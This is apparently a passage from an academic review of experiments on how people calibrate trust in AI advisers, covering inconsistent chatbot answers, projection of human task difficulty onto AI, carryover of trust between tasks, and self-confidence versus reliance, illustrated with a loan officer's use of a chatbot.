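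Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well people learn such patterns. They use "error boundary" to mean the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In their online game, workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also press a "compute" button, which neither earned nor cost them anything.

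When Marvin's errors followed a clean rule, workers gradually learned it. One worker stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and eventually realised that Marvin was unreliable on all small circles. Learning was harder when Marvin was sometimes right about the objects covered by the rule, but the share of workers who made the best choice still rose over time. In the hardest version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and on 15% of the others. The share who made the best choice then stayed near 50%, even though the analysis left out the lowest-scoring quarter of workers.

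The payoffs may explain part of this failure. In the easier versions, Marvin was always right about objects outside the rule, so accepting its advice on them earned 4 cents each time. In the hardest version, it was right about them 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). A worker who gave up on Marvin and always pressed "compute" would have lost very little. But random errors make the rule harder to find as well as less profitable to learn, and the experiment shows that people cope badly with the combination.

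Errors can look random even without sampling. Bansal and colleagues point out that a fixed classifier can have a fuzzy error boundary, for instance when it uses information the person can't see. Two applicants who look identical to the officer may differ in some detail of their payment history, and the classifier may be right about one and wrong about the other.

Something similar seems to happen with the best generative systems. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants. When one of the top 12 models failed anything in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed only one and got the other three right on all six tries. The errors are repeatable, but a person who sees one can't easily tell which similar question will cause the next. For the officer, this is almost as bad as true randomness, because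 she could remember that the chatbot fails on a particular application but will rarely see that application again.

### When people see only one of the answers

Chatbots usually show one answer at a time, so most users never see the variation. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied the wording and always started a new conversation. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it.

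They then gave 1,851 Americans one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in the other version, pushes a stranger into its path. Each participant first read one of six ChatGPT answers, three in favour of sacrificing one person to save five and three against. People who read an argument for the sacrifice found it more acceptable than people who read an argument against it, whether or not they knew the advice came from ChatGPT. In the version with the stranger, the advice reversed the majority view. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without it.

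The experiment measured how much the advice influenced people's stated judgements, which is close to reliance, and how independent they believed they were. It did not measure what they believed about ChatGPT or how they reacted to inconsistency, because nobody saw more than one answer. The analysis covers only the 767 participants who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. They had presumably paid more attention to the advice than the rest, so the effect on everyone may be smaller. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, followed up with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did, though it did not influence every kind of decision.

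This is how the earlier example suggests people would behave. Someone who sees a single answer has no evidence that another conversation would have produced the opposite one, and the participants would have had to ask again to find out. Knowing about the variation would matter, because a moral argument from ChatGPT is a poor reason to change one's mind if ChatGPT also argues the opposite.

### When people see several answers

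Lee and colleagues then tested how people respond when they do see the variation. They asked 252 people in the US and the UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, participants read one, two or three passages by an AI assistant called "Infomigo". Each passage named either the United Kingdom (the correct answer) or Germany. Participants then answered questions about the content and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

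People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity 0.16 standard deviations lower in a regression (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). Lee and colleagues also measured reliance, by counting how many people switched to the AI's answer after first giving a different one. When all the passages agreed, or there was only one, 54 of 57 switched. When two of the three passages named one country and the third named the other, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer.

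That is a fall from 95% to 70%, too large to attribute to chance. People switched about as often when the majority was wrong (11 of 16) as when it was right (27 of 38), so the fall doesn't show that they became better at spotting errors. Some of those who kept their first answer may have found a passage that supported it. One participant in the two-passage group gave this as a reason for thinking the earlier answer could be correct.

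Agreement between passages, however, had no visible effect on reliance. Fourteen of the 15 people who read a single passage switched to its answer, as did 40 of the 42 who read two or three matching passages. A single passage already persuaded nearly everyone, so additional matching passages could add little.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that conflicting passages improved comprehension, but this is less certain. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and the benefit appeared only after a statistical adjustment for the share of passages that were correct. Passages conflict exactly when that share is neither 0% nor 100%, so the effect of conflict is hard to separate from the effect of the share itself.

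In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had nineteen participants, nearly all graduate students, each consider one question with the help of GPT-4. Participants saw a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. After each of these, they filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the system seemed. The overall tests found no significant differences, but with so few people, only a very large effect would have shown up. The study did not measure reliance, so we can't tell from it whether anyone would have followed the ten answers less than the one.

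In the interviews, five participants worked on a puzzle about three girls. One of them concluded from the ten different answers that the model had no idea what it was talking about, and said, "If it's a single one, I'm more inclined to trust it." A participant with a question about planets trusted the answers because they agreed: "I wouldn't even check Google."

The puzzle shows why that is risky. Eight of the ten answers printed in the paper begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest child in her family. Two of those eight then contradict their first sentence by naming Clarissa. Anyone who went by the most common opening would have chosen the wrong girl. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right only 20% of the time, two matching answers would be right only 6% of the time, so repeating the question would make a careful user more confident in the wrong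 answer.

People react to disagreement between predictive models in much the same way. In the experiments for *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people made yes-or-no predictions with advice from one, three or five decision trees, each right 70% of the time. Unanimous advice encouraged overreliance, a single differing prediction reduced the pressure to conform, and wide disagreement confused people. Each tree was a fixed function that always gave the same output for the same input. People therefore seem to respond to visible conflicts in advice, whatever kind of system produces them. The main difference with generative systems is that a single one can give conflicting answers to the same question.

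### Unreliability or breadth

Some participants thought better of GPT-4 because its answers varied. One asked who invented the lightbulb, got ten varied responses, and said "it definitely shows it's very capable of giving out good information". Another, who had asked for advice on work and life, trusted the system more because it offered a choice. *Stochastic CHAOS* also argues that variation in a model's output is valuable.

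They are right when the different answers can all be true. One answer may credit Edison with the lightbulb and another may add Swan, and a reader who sees both learns more than from either alone. If the chatbot suggests a guarantor one day and a smaller loan the next, the officer has two options to consider. But Keira and Clarissa can't both be the answer to the puzzle, and an applicant can't be both a moderate and a serious risk on the same evidence. At least one answer is then wrong, and it is a mistake to treat the conflict as a sign of wide knowledge.

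Changes in the main answer are therefore evidence of unreliability, while changes in the supporting details may be a sign of breadth. Kelly and colleagues found that the less accurate of their 18 models generally also switched more between right and wrong answers, so a chatbot that keeps changing its answer to simple questions is probably a weaker one.

Treating variation as a sign of breadth is risky because someone who keeps asking until she gets an answer she likes will usually get one. The participant who liked having a choice explained, "I can always find some information that I really approve of." The classifier would give the officer the same label every time she asked about an application. But if the generator wrongly returns "approve" 20% of the time for an application that should fail, asking five times gives her a 67% chance of seeing at least one "approve". She could paste that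 answer into her file, and nobody who read it would know about the other four.

On average, people seem to treat conflicting answers to a factual question as a sign of unreliability, given the lower ratings and reduced switching that Lee and colleagues found. This evidence comes from a single question about Nobel laureates. Variation is most likely to be useful for advice and other open-ended requests, but the only evidence on those is comments from a few students. No experiment covered here has measured whether seeing several different pieces of advice makes people more or less likely to follow them.

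## How experience on one task shapes expectations for another

The loan officer knows the chatbot mostly from tasks unrelated to credit. She has seen it draft letters, tidy a spreadsheet and get the date of a public holiday wrong. She has to decide what, if anything, this implies about how well it reads a loan application.

She rarely has this problem with the classifier, because it does one job and everything it gets right or wrong is evidence about that job. She still has to generalise from one applicant to another, but all the applicants fill in the same form. When the chatbot makes a mistake, she first has to decide which of her beliefs about it to change. The wrong holiday could lower her trust in its dates, its facts or everything it does.

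### Easy mistakes and hard successes

People routinely use a colleague's performance on one task to predict performance on another, taking into account how hard each task is. They expect someone who can't add up a column of figures to probably be unable to value a bond, but they don't assume that everyone who can't value a bond is bad at addition. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people reason about AI in the same way, even though what is hard for people may not be hard for AI. They call this human projection.

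The first of the two parts of their model describes how people judge ability. Each adviser has a single level of ability, each task has a level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Even weak advisers usually get easy tasks right, so a success on an easy task is only weak evidence of ability, while a failure is strong evidence against it. On hard tasks, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Models of this kind are standard for scoring school tests.

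The second part is the projection itself:

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × true difficulty for AI

If *λ* is 0, a person knows exactly which tasks are hard for the AI, and if it is 1, she assumes that the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people. In Dreyfuss and Raux's derivation, *λ* is larger when she has poor information about the AI, because she then relies on what she knows about people.

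Suppose the officer thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong adviser would get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak adviser 80% and 20%. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs after one answer:

| What she sees | Chance that it is strong | Chance that it gets another hard question right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Failure on an easy question | 9% | 24% |
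| Failure on a hard question | 33% | 33% |
| Success on an easy question | 55% | 42% |
| Success on a hard question | 75% | 50% |

Failure on the easy task does by far the most damage. (Dreyfuss and Raux's formal condition for failures has its inequality reversed, but their predictions and verbal explanation match the table.) The arithmetic is sound if the task is easy for the chatbot. If she has only assumed this because the task is easy for people, she is drawing a strong conclusion from an ordinary mistake.

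### The mathematics questions

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux measured how many adults got each of 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test wrong. They then gave the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5 (the August 2023 version), which got 82% right. Its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the questions. It failed about a fifth of the easiest questions and about a fifth of the hardest.

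Next, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. But participants put it at about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, although ChatGPT's actual accuracy was roughly the same on both. With each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a question wrong, the estimate fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 for a person.

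Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the slope may be gentler because people thought of ChatGPT as someone very good at mathematics, rather than because they only half believed in the comparison with humans. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the random person, the slope was nearly the same as the one for ChatGPT.

Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chances of answering a hard question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and made the estimate again. Success on a hard question raised the estimate by about 13 points more than success on an easy one. Failure on an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Both differences fit the model, but the evidence for the second is weaker. The design may have understated the second difference because everyone was predicting performance on a hard question, and some people may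 have thought an easy question had little bearing on that.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and in the tests of repeated questions described earlier, the best models of 2026 seldom failed questions that most people find easy. The officer will therefore see far fewer mistakes on easy questions than a user in 2023 did, but the model predicts that she will still take any she sees very seriously.

### Mistakes that no person would make

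Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection outside mathematics, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes gives a good answer to a question the parent didn't ask. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about the best brand of baby food, but the first is an understandable mistake and few people would make the second.

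The researchers searched real conversations for pairs like this, in which parents rated both answers equally useless but one mistake much more reasonable. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half the parents saw the reasonable mistakes and half saw the unreasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but the fall was 75% larger after the unreasonable mistakes. At the end, parents could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones.

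Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of one group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the other (about 6) used Dewey. These numbers are small, so the choice of link is much better evidence.

Although Dewey uses a language model, it matches each question to a stock of answers that people have already checked rather than writing its own. It looks like a generative system but works more like a predictive model. The experiment therefore shows how people react to strange mistakes from a conversational system, whether or not that system generates its text.

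People seem to judge algorithms in general harshly for easy errors, not just those they can converse with. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments on "blatant" mistakes, meaning those that even people with limited expertise recognise with confidence, and found that people relied less on an algorithm's decision support after seeing it make them. Generative AI may give people more occasions to judge this way, because one chatbot handles everything from spelling to tax law, while a credit classifier handles only applications. But the classifier can make a blatant mistake too, for instance by flagging an applicant with a high income and a spotless record.

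Avoiding a tool because of its silliest mistakes can backfire. If a chatbot answers a loan officer's question about an applicant's debts with advice on mortgages, she will notice at once and lose a minute. A plausible but wrong debt figure could cost the bank the loan. If she switches to a system whose mistakes are more humanlike, its errors may be harder to catch.

### All or nothing

Projection should also affect which jobs people hand over to AI. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, someone who projects fully will never settle on using AI for only the easy tasks or only the hard ones. If she sees it beat people on hard tasks, she concludes that it is more able than people and must beat them on easy tasks too. If she sees it do worse than people on easy tasks, she stops using it altogether. She can also avoid AI forever, because without using it she never sees evidence that would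 change her mind.

Researchers tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice decisions, each time giving a problem to a person or to the AI and learning whether their pick had solved it. They then decided who would do ten problems of each type. The best choice was people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

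Some participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others worked with a "black box" that the instructions described without reference to humans. In the end, 34% of the 59 people with Morgan gave it both types of problem, compared with 15% of the 58 people with the black box. The best choice was also more common with the black box (73%) than with Morgan (55%).

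Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that presenting an AI as humanlike increases projection. The presentation also made people more optimistic about the AI, which alone could lead them to use it for everything. But the difference in full adoption between Morgan, the humanlike AI, and the black box stayed about the same after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. People who thought Morgan was good at one type of problem also tended to think it was good at the other, while by the end there was no such link for the black box. Both findings support the projection explanation.

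The evidence for an increase in best choices is weaker than the evidence for a drop in full adoption. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less full adoption with the black box, but no increase in best choices. Many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so the researchers repeated the experiment with labels that made the difficulty clear.

Full projection can't describe most participants, since more than half of those with Morgan settled on the split that the theory rules out. The mistake of giving the AI everything would also lower the average score only slightly, from 14.4 right answers out of 20 with the best split to 13.2. People alone would average 10.1. With so little to gain from the best split, some participants may not have bothered to work out the difference.

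### Which tasks people connect

People link tasks by subject as well as by difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

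For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates didn't change. To learn more from each participant, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed those pairs more often. On a final test set, BERT ranked a pair that had changed beliefs above one that hadn't 81% of the time, compared with 60% for predictions based only on whether the first answer was right. People therefore generalise in ways that are similar enough to predict.

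BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change people's expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their expectations about arithmetic. It also predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colour would have little effect on expectations about a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong one would be more likely to change them, much as projection implies. Overall, the predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

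People seem to expect an AI to be more consistently good across subjects than a person. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, then estimate how another player had done. Some estimated a person's performance and others an AI's. They expected the AI to score higher and to vary less from one type of problem to another. Those who received no feedback thought the AI had beaten them by 3 questions out of 12, and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. Someone who expects an AI to be this consistent has more reason to judge its ability in one subject by how it did in another.

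### Why a better model could do worse

A model's extra ability can become a problem when users generalise from it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user works out that the first model is good only for arithmetic and uses it for nothing else. She sees the second solve difficult calculus problems, assumes it can do all mathematics, and uses it for single-variable calculus too.

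If she has 100 questions in each subject, the first model gives her 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and the second gives her 200 right and 100 wrong. Her accuracy falls from 100% to 67%, although the second model can do everything the first can. She is worse off with the second model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's right and wrong answers, and gave errors more weight for more cautious users. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for a user who acts on any answer she thinks is more likely right than wrong. For a user who has to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

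The gap in scores is tiny, and the score doesn't measure total harm. At the 99% setting, it mostly reflects how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it went on to get wrong. On those questions, the expected chance of a right answer was slightly over 60% for both models and a little higher for GPT-4. The score is also relative to each model's own errors, so making fewer errors barely improves GPT-4's score. A user could trust GPT-4's mistakes slightly more and still suffer less total harm. The expectations were also BERT's estimates, and nobody actually chose where to use the models. The calculus example shows that a more capable model can do worse where people choose to use it, but these scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

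### From the end of one task to the start of the next

Vafa and colleagues studied the effect of a single answer, while Biswas and colleagues followed people's beliefs through all ten trials of one task and into the next, which let them measure carryover. For every 10 points higher a belief was at the end of one task, the starting belief on the next was about 3 points higher. Carryover would have been zero if people had reset their beliefs completely.

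Some of those 3 points probably have nothing to do with experience. An optimist will give high estimates both at the end of the grammar task and at the start of travel planning, even if she has learned nothing in between. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with herself, the figure fell to 0.4 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But that test may underestimate carryover, because it has only two observations per person, and a starting belief that happens to be high on one task also tends to raise the belief at the end of that task.

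The order of the tasks provides cleaner evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. An assistant that was 10 points more accurate on the previous task raised people's starting expectations for the next one by about 0.9 points. Someone who came to travel planning from the image questions, where the assistant was right 90% of the time, would therefore start about 5 points higher than someone who came from grammar, where it was right 30% of the time. This suggests that experience carries over, but by less than the 3-point figure implies.

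Participants also had little idea which task would suit the assistant. Its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% across grammar, travel planning and images, but participants' starting beliefs were roughly the same for all three, after accounting for their earlier beliefs and a few personal traits.

### How much should carry over?

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would fully reset her expectations for each new task, so they count any carryover as irrational. This would be right if performance on one task carried no information about performance on the next. But when the same system does both tasks, a user has good reason to think that its performance on one is informative about the other. A well-made model is likely to be better than a poor one at many things, so a user who doesn't know how good her model is can learn something about its quality from any task.

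Suppose the officer thinks that accuracy varies for two reasons: some systems are better than others overall, and each system has its own strong and weak tasks. If she knows from long use how accurate the chatbot is on letters, the share of her surprise that should carry over to credit is

warranted carryover = shared variation / (shared variation + task-specific variation)

If a user expected 70% on letters, found 90%, and thinks the two tasks share half of the variation, she should raise her expectation for credit from 70% to 80%. Resetting fully to 70% is correct only if she thinks the tasks share none of it.

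After only ten answers, a person would know less about the assistant's accuracy on one task, so less should carry over to another. If her initial belief counts as much as ten answers, she should move halfway to the accuracy she observes, and the carryover should also be halved. The effect of 0.9 points for every 10 is therefore right for someone who thinks that about 18% of the variation in accuracy is shared across tasks. That share doesn't seem too high for one assistant doing three tasks. The researchers had scripted the accuracy for each task separately, so accuracy on grammar did not predict accuracy on travel planning, but participants couldn't have known that.

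Dreyfuss and Raux are similarly reluctant to call projection a bias. A typical user doesn't know what a system learned from, so her natural first guess is that it will perform as people would. Learning about each task separately would avoid false conclusions, but it would take longer, and she might miss out on a useful tool in the meantime. How much harm a wrong first guess does depends on how closely the AI's strengths match human ones. Neither projection nor carryover is irrational in itself, so to establish a bias, a study has to show that people project or carry over more than their information justifies.

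### From one system to another

Richardson and colleagues ran a survey experiment on several unrelated algorithms to test whether carryover between tasks persists when the system also changes. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people who had seen one algorithm do badly at tasks such as forecasting or sorting items into categories were less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues propose that the bad experience reduces willingness by lowering joint efficacy.

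Carryover therefore also occurs with predictive models. It may even be harder to justify between separate predictive models, which can come from different developers and learn from different data. Still, one model's failure might be evidence about another. If the bank's fraud detector turns out to be useless, the officer has some reason to wonder how carefully the bank chose its credit classifier, but much less reason to doubt a chatbot from another company.

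People may draw that conclusion anyway because they tend to treat AI as a single group. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis in which participants who watched one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general. They were less likely to extend distrust of one person to other people.

Beliefs carried over from other tasks influence decisions for longer with generative AI than with predictive models. A loan officer who uses a chatbot for letters and spreadsheets every day can often see at once whether it has done them well. Until she learns how its advice on loans turned out, most of her evidence about how well it judges credit comes from work that has little to do with credit.

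## Beliefs about one's own ability and about the partnership

Whether the loan officer follows the chatbot depends on her opinion of both the chatbot and her own judgement.

### Trust in the system against confidence in oneself

The classical rule is that people hand over control when their trust in the system exceeds their confidence in themselves, and otherwise keep it. Lee and Moray stated it in 1994, in work on a simulated pasteurisation plant that people could run by hand or leave to automatic controls. Following the rule is sensible for someone who must choose between manual and automatic control, provided that their trust and self-confidence are both accurate.

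Later experiments with predictive systems disagree about which of the two beliefs matters. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones, first alone and then with an alarm whose signals were right either 90% or 70% of the time. They set the difficulty so that an unaided person's accuracy would fall between that of the two alarms. Students who trusted their alarm more relied on it more, but self-confidence made no detectable difference to reliance. Students' confidence in themselves was about as high as their trust in the better alarm, although that alarm was clearly more accurate than they were.

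Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found the reverse. Participants' decisions to accept or reject the AI's suggestions depended on their confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI. The task, which they describe in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), consisted of 30 chess puzzles. Each of the 100 participants chose a move alone before deciding with the AI's help.

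Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that both beliefs matter. In their study, 121 people read short summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether a share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction and its stated accuracy, and could change their own prediction. The researchers randomly assigned the stated accuracy to be 51% or 80%. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's prediction when it contradicted their first one.

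| Confidence in first prediction | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% |

The AI's stated accuracy clearly mattered to confident people, but its effect on unsure people was too small to be sure of. That makes some sense, since a person who is only guessing loses little by switching to another guess. But confident people still kept their own prediction about 70% of the time when an AI with a stated accuracy of 80% contradicted them, which is reasonable only if they thought they could predict share prices more accurately than that.

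An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* shows an even steeper decline. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched 81.8% of the time at the lowest of five confidence levels and 35.9% of the time at the highest. The analysis included only 27 people, so these figures are rough.

These results look less contradictory given when each study asked about self-confidence. Wiczorek and Meyer asked students once, after a whole block of products, so their measure couldn't capture changes in confidence from one product to the next. The stock-market study measured confidence in each prediction, and the chess study also tracked it from puzzle to puzzle. Confidence that changes from case to case can help explain why choices do too, whereas a general opinion of the AI mostly stays the same. Self-confidence may therefore have seemed to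 matter more in the chess study partly because it varied more.

Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves for mistakes that the AI had caused. This can keep a player relying on a weak AI. She makes more wrong moves, loses confidence in herself, and then accepts even more of the AI's suggestions. She is following the classical rule, but she underestimates her own ability.

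### How much each belief counts

The multipurpose assistant in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues allows a more exact comparison, because participants also rated their confidence in themselves after every trial. Together with their belief in the AI, these ratings served to predict whether they would delegate the next question. With both beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out the adjustments for task and trial, the result was

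log-odds of delegating = constant + 1.92 × belief in the AI − 1.54 × self-confidence

The standard errors are 0.32 and 0.34. The classical rule implies that people care only about the difference between the two beliefs, so the coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign. The estimates differ in size by 0.38, only slightly more than either standard error, so they are compatible with the rule.

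These numbers give little support to Biswas and colleagues' conclusion that delegation depends mainly on beliefs about the AI. When they added belief to the model, the coefficient for self-confidence grew in size from −1.08 to −1.54, which contradicts the claim in their introduction that self-confidence did not predict delegation once beliefs were taken into account.

The coefficients also show that people follow the rule only loosely. For someone who is equally likely to delegate or not, a 20-point rise in belief in the AI raises the chance of delegating to 59%, while a 20-point rise in self-confidence lowers it to 42%. If people followed the rule strictly, these chances would be 100% and 0%. Part of this looseness probably arises because participants often left their reported beliefs unchanged.

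Generative AI as such does not explain the contrast with the chess study, because Biswas and colleagues used scripted answers that were simply right or wrong. Their participants decided whether to delegate before seeing the AI's answer, so they had to rely on their general opinions of the AI and themselves. The chess players had already chosen a move, so their confidence could be about that specific move.

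Another explanation, which Colombatto and colleagues suggest, is that players learned little that could inform their confidence in the AI, because chess has a single objective and the AI offered only moves. Complex tasks such as running a plant or planning an event would give people more to judge. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why belief in the AI mattered so much to the participants in Biswas and colleagues' study, who in one of the three tasks only had to say whether a sentence was grammatical.

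### Choosing to look at a generated plan

Colombatto and colleagues tested the classical rule with generated text. In their first study, in early 2024, 200 Americans planned a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in generative AI to plan it, from 1 to 7. They could then write the plan alone or press a button to see one that GPT-4 had written in advance. The most complete plan for each event would win $10.

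The 200 participants asked for the AI's plan for 81% of events; 126 asked every time and 16 never did. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five (coefficient 1.64), and the same rise in self-confidence divided them by about five (−1.68). Decisions to seek help fit the classical pattern better with generative AI than with most of the predictive systems.

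How people's confidence in themselves compared with their confidence in the AI largely determined whether they opened its advice, but these beliefs mattered much less once they had opened it. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by how similar the submitted plan was to the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. One standard deviation more confidence in the AI was associated with only 0.02 more similarity, and one standard deviation more self-confidence with 0.03 less. More than half of the plans written after asking for help were over 80% similar to the AI's.

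People also make this two-step decision when a classifier shows its label only on request, but they can then only accept or reject the label. The officer can keep parts of a plan, so her doubts could still affect what she keeps, though these results suggest that they do so only slightly.

After finishing each plan, people rated their confidence again. Those who had asked for advice now had more confidence in the AI than those who hadn't, while those who had declined it had gained confidence in themselves. Because people chose whether to ask for advice, these differences may not have been caused by using AI or working alone. Someone who expects to plan a good dinner party is more likely both to decline help and to feel good about the result.

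### What advice does when people don't choose it

Colombatto and colleagues removed that choice in a second study. They randomly assigned 146 people to receive AI plans for the second and third of four events, and 154 people to receive none. Everyone planned the first and last events alone.

Advice raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Since chance had decided who received it, the advice itself must have caused the difference. (The comparison group had to imagine having used the AI, so some of the effect may be the difference between a real plan and an imagined one.)

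Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that advice boosted people's confidence in themselves. If it did, that would be important, because the classical rule depends on the difference between a user's confidence in herself and her confidence in the AI. If both rose equally, she would have no more reason than before to check the AI's work or to distrust her own.

The evidence for this second boost is weak. Advice made no difference for people who started with average self-confidence (*p* = 0.999). The claim rests on an interaction (*p* = 0.042), in which earlier self-confidence predicted later self-confidence less strongly among people who received advice. By that estimate, someone who started one standard deviation below average ended about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without it, while someone who started one standard deviation above average ended about 0.11 lower. Advice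 seems to have moved people towards average self-confidence, which boosted only those who started below it.

People who copied more of the advice did report more confidence in both themselves and the AI. But they chose how much to copy, so this finding has the same weakness as the first study.

Neither effect lasted. When participants planned the last event alone, those who had received advice did not differ reliably from the rest in their confidence in themselves or in the AI. A loop in which each use of AI makes the next more likely would require beliefs to persist between tasks, and two pieces of advice were not enough to make them persist.

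### The invitations nobody missed

Before the first study, Colombatto and colleagues removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. The plan for the dinner party, for example, did not mention sending invitations. They later had GPT-4 check whether each participant's plan included the missing step. The step appeared in 30% of the plans by people who had declined advice and 15% of those by people who had asked for it.

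In the second study, the researchers removed more steps from each plan. People without advice included 25% of the missing steps, and people with advice included 18%. The gap is smaller than in the first study, but random assignment makes it better evidence that seeing an incomplete plan causes people to leave steps out.

Colombatto and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not check the output thoroughly. However, most people who planned alone, with no output to check, also forgot these steps. The advice may have done harm earlier, by giving people a list that looked finished and leaving them no reason to think up their own.

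Advice still made the plans better overall. In the second study, plans made with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for plans made without it. A person who judges the AI by the whole plan will therefore be right that it helped but won't know what it left out.

Omissions are a problem for this kind of comparison because the output does not show that anything is missing. If a classifier's label contradicts the officer's first opinion, she knows that one of them is wrong. But if a chatbot's four paragraphs omit an applicant's second mortgage, nothing in the text conflicts with her opinion, so she has no reason to change her trust in the chatbot or her confidence in herself.

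### Confidence that comes from the system

*As Confidence Aligns* reports an experiment in which people's self-confidence partly depended on the system, whereas the classical rule treats it as a separate quantity that a person brings to the comparison. The 270 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, judging 40 cases alone, then 40 with a classifier, then another 40 alone. The classifier was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants working without it were right about 64% of the time.

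While participants worked with the classifier, their average confidence in their own first answers moved closer to 80.4%. Individuals' confidence tended to move toward the classifier's, whether it had started higher or lower, but their accuracy did not change. At the end, after the classifier had been removed, participants who received no feedback still had confidence closer to the classifier's than at the start. Among those who learned after each case whether they had been right, the lasting effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

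The change made most people more overconfident. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 were already more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the classifier, so moving towards its level of confidence took them further from their own accuracy. Before they encountered the classifier, more accurate people had been slightly more confident, but this weak link had disappeared afterwards.

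This is a problem for anyone who uses the classical rule, because the officer would be comparing the classifier with an estimate of their own ability that the classifier had helped to shape. The effect can even reduce reliance. Among participants who received the classifier's advice and made the final decision, those whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the classifier's advice was right.

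However, everyone worked with the same classifier, and no group worked through all 120 cases without one. People who give extreme ratings at first may drift towards moderate ones with practice, which would also bring them closer to 80.4%. Alignment is the more likely explanation because the ratings changed sharply when the classifier appeared, but a second classifier with an average confidence of 60% would have shown which explanation was right.

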